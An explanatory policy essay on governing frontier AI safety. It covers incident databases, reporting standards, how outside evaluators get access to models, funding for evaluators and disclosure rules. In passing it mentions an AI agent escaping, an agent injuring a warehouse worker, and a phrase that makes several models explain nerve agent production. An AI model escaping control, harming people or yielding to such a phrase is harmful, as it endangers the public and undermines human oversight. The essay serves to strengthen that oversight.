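Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. That should make peer pressure easier to organise, since their chief executives can all meet in one room, but it makes anonymous reporting much harder. NASA can keep a pilot's identity secret because there are many thousands of pilots. A report of strange behaviour by a powerful new AI model may reveal its developer even if the company's name is left out.

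AI developers also have more to lose by sharing information. In 1979 most American power companies had local monopolies, so telling another company about a faulty valve cost them no customers. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers. Wei and Heim think this competition could discourage them from reporting voluntarily, and note that the labour unions that help to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes hardly exist in AI. Unlike reactor operators, AI developers don't have to pay for one another's accidents, so they have less reason to inspect one another, although a disaster at one company could still bring stricter rules for all of them.

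The speed of change in AI would strain arrangements like INPO's. If an inspector returned after 17 months, a nuclear plant would have the same reactor, but an AI developer might have replaced its main model several times. Warnings about a model may also be obsolete within months, whereas a notice about a relief valve stays useful for as long as any plant uses that valve. AI failures are also harder to repair than the flaws on the CVE list, because retraining a model may only make a harmful answer less likely, while a software patch can fix a flaw completely.

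People also disagree about what counts as harm from AI. A plane crash is clearly an accident, but the AI incident databases and the reporting laws each define an incident differently. Wei and Heim warn that vague definitions help companies avoid reporting. When the rules on safety defects in cars were unclear, manufacturers told American regulators that the problems under investigation were unrelated to safety, and one manufacturer later recalled cars for those same problems.

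Secrecy about models may be the hardest difference to overcome. Security researchers could often find software flaws by examining a product they had bought, and the NRC has its own inspectors at nuclear plants. Outsiders can't see how a company trained its AI model, or what the model does inside the company, unless the company agrees or a law requires it. INPO could keep its findings private while the NRC, which had legal powers, inspected the same plants and published much of what it learned. In the United States, AI companies already exchange some warnings privately through the Frontier Model Forum, but no federal agency has the right to inspect them as the NRC inspects nuclear plants.

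## How could official and informal safety work be made to fit together?

Official bodies and the informal network could work together much more closely without merging. Researchers and standards bodies have produced detailed designs for describing incidents in the same way, giving testers secure access to models, and paying evaluators without letting developers choose them. Ideas for sharing evaluations between countries and making governments publish their results are less developed. One hostile government or budget cut could do more damage under a design that centralises more of the work.

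### A common number and form for incidents

If a volunteer database lists a chatbot failure as incident 700 and a national regulator lists it as case 12, nobody can tell from the numbers that they are the same event. In 2022 McGregor and colleagues proposed an identifier made up of a prefix for the organisation that assigned the number, the incident number and the variant number. The third recorded variant of incident 700 in the AI Incident Database would be AIID:700.3. A country that started its own database would use its own prefix. This would prevent two databases from using the same identifier for different events, but when both list the same event, somebody would still have to record that the entries match.

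The European standards body ETSI set out a fuller scheme in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (March 2026), which describes a directory of incident databases and related resources. Each entry gives a resource's type, name, address and contact details. Any connected server can hold a copy, so the directory has no central owner. ETSI modelled it on a decentralised system for numbering software flaws that was developed in Luxembourg.

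ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) adds a common record with 30 fields, derived from the OECD's reporting form. Eight are compulsory, including a description of the incident, its severity and the type of harm. The date, the country and the name of the AI product are optional, and there is no field for an incident number, so two records of the same event might contain almost nothing that a computer could match. The list of severity levels also includes "incident" twice, so the standard needs another revision.

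Researchers now match incident records across databases themselves. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC store different information about each incident. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues combined those two databases with the OECD monitor. They had to check every OECD entry for actual harm and then group records of the same event, which left 9,001 incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) had earlier counted 9,705 entries in the same three databases, but it counted an event three times if all three listed it.

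Adopting a common record format would mainly take up a database's editors' time. Converting the AI Incident Database's roughly 1,500 incidents would take about 250 hours if each one took an editor ten minutes. That is a lot of work for volunteers, but a government could easily pay for it if it wanted to.

The main objection to a shared definition is that definitions have legal consequences. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the definition of an incident helps to determine companies' obligations and liabilities. AIAAIC counts events that could cause harm as well as those that do. A law with a definition that broad might overwhelm officials with minor reports, while a volunteer database that adopted California's narrow definition would lose most of its entries. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* standardises how countries report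 incidents but leaves each country free to decide how to respond. Databases can similarly share a way of describing events without agreeing on which ones to include.

### One report for every authority

Someone who wants to report an AI failure has to choose between several forms. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists separate ones for AIAAIC, the AI Vulnerability Database and MITRE, among others. Frontier developers also have separate legal duties to report in California, New York and the EU.

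EU law already contains part of a solution for high-risk AI systems. Under the rules that ETSI reprints, a company reports a serious incident to one national authority, which must tell the European Commission immediately. If the incident may have violated fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights. Some companies that already report under equivalent EU rules have to report only violations of fundamental rights this way. The proposed delay to these duties may also delay evidence of how well they work.

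A single intake point for all AI incidents could extend this arrangement:

1. The developer answers one set of questions that covers every relevant law.
2. Software compares the answers with each law's definition and deadline, and sends the report to the authorities entitled to it.
3. An editor removes names, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.
4. The public databases receive the edited version with a common incident number.

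In the earlier example of an AI agent that broke a warehouse worker's arm, the developer would file one report by New York's deadline of 4 March instead of reporting to three authorities on three dates. The volunteers would learn of the accident even if no journalist covered it.

The running costs are unknown, and legislators would have to agree on what the public may see. More seriously, companies might admit less if every regulator could read every answer. The intake point should therefore handle only compulsory reports. Voluntary reports of near-misses could go to a separate body with no power to punish, as pilots' reports go to NASA. Two channels are less convenient than one, but they protect the reports that companies could most easily withhold.

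### CSET's three kinds of reporting

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) proposed combining three channels. Laws would require companies to report certain incidents, companies could volunteer others, and members of the public could report harm directly. Dixon and Frase based this design on their study of older fields. In American healthcare, for example, voluntary reporting missed many incidents, and states adopted a national list of serious medical errors in different ways, which made their data hard to combine.

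Dixon and Frase call their framework "federated", a word McGregor uses for independent databases that share records. They mean something more centralised, in which one authority sets minimum requirements that agencies and outside groups adapt. Although Frase sat on the board of the organisation that runs the AI Incident Database, the two conclude that public reports alone are not enough.

| Part of the proposal | Progress by December 2026 |
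|---|---|
| Compulsory reports | In force in California and for the most powerful models in the EU; due in New York and Illinois in January 2027 |
| Voluntary reports | Federal guidance since October 2026; H.R. 9333 is still before Congress |
| Reports from the public | Still mainly the work of volunteers |
| A standard classification | The OECD form and the ETSI record, both optional |
| An independent investigation board | Not part of the state laws |
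| Automatic recording, like an aircraft's flight recorder | An ETSI security standard tells operators to log what systems and users do |

The clearest link between CSET and this progress is that ETSI lists the 2024 paper in its bibliography and cites the 2025 follow-up, which proposed standard contents for a compulsory report. The progress doesn't prove that CSET influenced anyone, since legislators may have reached similar ideas independently.

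The investigation board is the most important missing part. A database can record that an AI agent escaped, but investigators are needed to interview the engineers and examine their logs. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR investigated with no legal power to demand evidence. A permanent board would need expert staff and the right to compel evidence, both of which take money and political effort to secure.

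Fear of lawsuits would be an obstacle here too. In transport, American law addresses this by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in civil suits for damages. An AI board could have the same rule, though victims would still need another way to obtain the facts.

### Can one evaluation serve several jurisdictions?

If every jurisdiction demanded its own evaluation, evaluators would soon run out of capacity. METR's study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. Four similar studies would take 112 person-weeks, or 16 percent of the annual working time of an evaluator with 15 staff. If one jurisdiction commissioned the full study and the other three each spent four person-weeks checking it, the total would be 40 person-weeks, or 6 percent.

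The California and Illinois laws already allow a limited form of this, but Kalkar and colleagues sensibly warn against automatically applying a finding to another jurisdiction, group of users or version of a system, because the risks may differ. Developers might also seek out the most lenient jurisdiction and use its approval everywhere else.

Governments could avoid both problems by accepting each other's test evidence but making their own decisions. A second authority would obtain the test plan and raw results, confirm that they concern the same version of the model, and repeat a random sample of the tests. It would then add any tests that local languages or laws required. This would work well for testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. It would save much less effort on a recruitment tool, because countries define unlawful discrimination differently.

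### Common security rules for outside testers

To make up for the lack of agreed security rules, Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, propose a common framework. It uses three levels of access:

- **Black-box:** the tester can send questions and read the answers.
- **Grey-box:** the tester also sees some internal data and may be able to retrain the model on new examples.
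- **White-box:** the tester sees everything, including the model's weights and training data.

The framework then rates how much each type of access increases risks such as model theft or misuse of a stolen password. Reading a model's internals carries a high risk of theft, and changing them is the most dangerous type of access overall. Even asking the model questions carries some risk, because someone could use the answers to train a copy.

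To test whether retraining would stop a model from refusing to discuss nerve agents, an evaluator would need grey-box access. The developer would provide an isolated environment, and the contract would set a deadline for reporting a dangerous result. The evaluator's login would expire when the test ended.

Developers would be responsible for technical controls and would share most other duties, such as training and monitoring, with evaluators. The burden would be hardest on small evaluators because they might have to pass a security assessment before getting any access.

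The framework doesn't require a developer to give anyone access, and a developer could use a "high" risk rating as an excuse to refuse. The ratings rest partly on expert opinion, and Hurel and colleagues want data from real evaluations to improve them. They also left out access by government regulators, so the framework can't be used to decide whether an official body should see more than METR does. But it would make refusals easier to judge, because security would be a much less convincing explanation if an evaluator met every agreed control and the developer still refused.

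### A pooled fund for evaluators

Security rules would not stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues proposed a fund that would separate the companies that pay from the people who evaluate them:

1. A law requires companies to pay a fee in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much work their systems take to evaluate.
2. An administrator collects the money. Neither companies nor evaluators have a role in governing it.
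3. Qualified evaluators bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee compares costs only among bids that meet its technical and security requirements.
4. The company can challenge the chosen evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but can't pick a replacement.
5. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages, whatever the findings.

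Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeat tests and incident response, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. Other parts would pay for public reports, administration, new methods and help for new evaluators.

A company that objected to a request for information would have to suggest an alternative. An arbitration authority would settle any remaining dispute with a legally binding decision. A separate panel of evaluators would review disputes about findings. Evaluators could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding documents.

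Different groups would see different parts of the results:

| Reader | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| The evaluated company and the body that oversees evaluators | The full report |
| Regulators and courts | The full report, where the company needs to correct something |
| Arbitrators and review panels | The parts relevant to a dispute |
| A business that uses another company's model | Findings about its own system and use |
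| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous patterns from many evaluations |
| The public | A statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limitations, plus anonymous patterns |

Kalkar and colleagues give no total cost, but it might be roughly $6 million a year for ten developers, or $600,000 each. This assumes that each developer has two evaluations a year as long as METR's study of Anthropic, which would occupy about 12 full-time evaluators, and that each evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including overheads. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay 0.12 percent of its revenue. Deeper tests, the reserve and administration could make the cost several times higher, but it would still be affordable.

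Compulsory fees have precedents. Companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American auditors, and drug companies help pay for government reviews of their products. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is a weaker model. A separate trust holds its money, but the board depends on Meta to keep adding to the trust.

The conflict the authors want to remove is real, even though they could benefit from the fund. The fund could bring guaranteed work to their employers, which evaluate AI. Two of the authors also run a project on new evaluation methods, the kind of work one part of the fund would support.

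The strongest objection is that whoever controlled the administrator could influence the choice of evaluator for every developer. Kalkar and colleagues would have a public body approve the administrator's budget and fees, and independent auditors check its accounts. They also suggest that the body that approves evaluators could sit outside government. These safeguards would make abuse easier to detect, but a determined government could still change the law. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the necessary institutions don't exist yet.

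Tiered publication could also leave the public with less information than it gets now, because a short official statement might replace the detailed criticism of developers' reasoning that METR publishes. A law should therefore make the public statement a minimum and let evaluators publish more, subject to limits on trade secrets and dangerous information.

### A duty to publish

When the US centre stopped publishing in June 2026, the public had no guaranteed way to learn what it had found or why it had stopped. There is no established way to prevent this, but a law or testing agreement could require an official body to publish, within 90 days of each test, either a summary or a notice explaining what it was withholding and why. If it did neither, a second organisation named in advance could publish the unclassified results. For the US centre, that might be an independent evaluator or the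 UK institute.

Public disclosure can change companies' behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. AI companies also narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public.

But compulsory disclosure can become a formality. After American regulators issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began disclosing cyber risks regardless of how exposed they were, and the disclosures became less useful for predicting later breaches. A notice from a testing body should therefore name the model version, the tests and the category of any missing results.

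Officials would need time to remove sensitive details, but losing access could be a bigger problem. The American and British bodies rely on developers' consent, and a developer might withdraw if it could not block publication. A notice is a modest demand, however, because METR, Apollo and Transluce already have the right to disclose how redactions affect their conclusions. The fallback would work best for results that need little secrecy, such as scores on public benchmarks.

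### Who should do what?

Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should supply evidence and let others decide what to do about it, and that the people who set rules should not apply them. A sensible division of work would give each body the tasks that depend on a power or kind of trust the others lack.

| Body | What it alone has | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Legal power to demand documents and punish companies | Enforce access, receive compulsory reports, order corrections |
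| Government institute | Classified knowledge and staff cleared to use it | Test for dangerous weapons and hacking abilities, build shared tools |
| Independent evaluator | Freedom to criticise both developers and governments | Check their claims, study neglected risks, publish the results |
| Incident database | Openness to reports from anyone, with no power to punish | Keep a public record, including harms that no law covers |
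| Industry forum | Competitors' trust that their warnings will stay confidential | Spread urgent warnings and fixes |

Suppose a company discovers a phrase that makes several developers' models explain how to produce a nerve agent. It warns its competitors through the forum that day. The institute tests whether the answers would actually help someone make the agent, and the regulator orders a developer that ignored the warning to fix its model. An independent evaluator checks the fix, and the database records the incident once the details are safe to publish. If the regulator also ran the exchange of warnings, companies might consult their lawyers before telling anyone.

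### Which overlaps are worth keeping?

Two teams can catch more faults than one, but having them use the same test can remove that benefit. If each team misses 20 percent of serious faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2) will get past both. If they use the same test and its blind spot makes them miss the same faults, 20 percent will still get past both.

A single incident database can miss many of the incidents that others record. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues identified, 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor. The other 2,872 were in one or both of the human-edited databases. A government that kept only the human-edited records would lose about two-thirds of the incidents. If it kept only the OECD monitor, it would lose the editors' judgement and any incidents the software had missed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident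 monitoring* (2026) also concludes that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor complement each other, even though they probably share many news sources.

Official disclosures have larger gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the financial filings of the companies involved. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before or after. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democracy. American law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so these omissions may be legal, but they show why a legal reporting scheme can't replace a public database with a different purpose.

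A single system is also easier to shut down or capture. The CVE list nearly lost its only funder, whereas METR and the UK institute could still publish after the US centre stopped publishing. Researchers elsewhere could also keep studying bias after the UK institute dropped it. ETSI's directory offers only partial protection, because copying the directory doesn't preserve the databases it lists.

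Some overlaps are therefore worth paying for:

- separate teams with different methods and funders testing for the most dangerous abilities
- human-edited incident databases alongside automated and official ones
- complete copies of important databases in more than one country
- at least one organisation outside the government concerned that can publish test results.

Governments can safely remove repeated paperwork, such as separate forms for the same incident or several security checks on the same evaluator. With only a few hundred specialists, they can't have a second team repeat every test. A second team is most valuable where a missed fault could kill many people, and least valuable where a developer could easily fix it after release.
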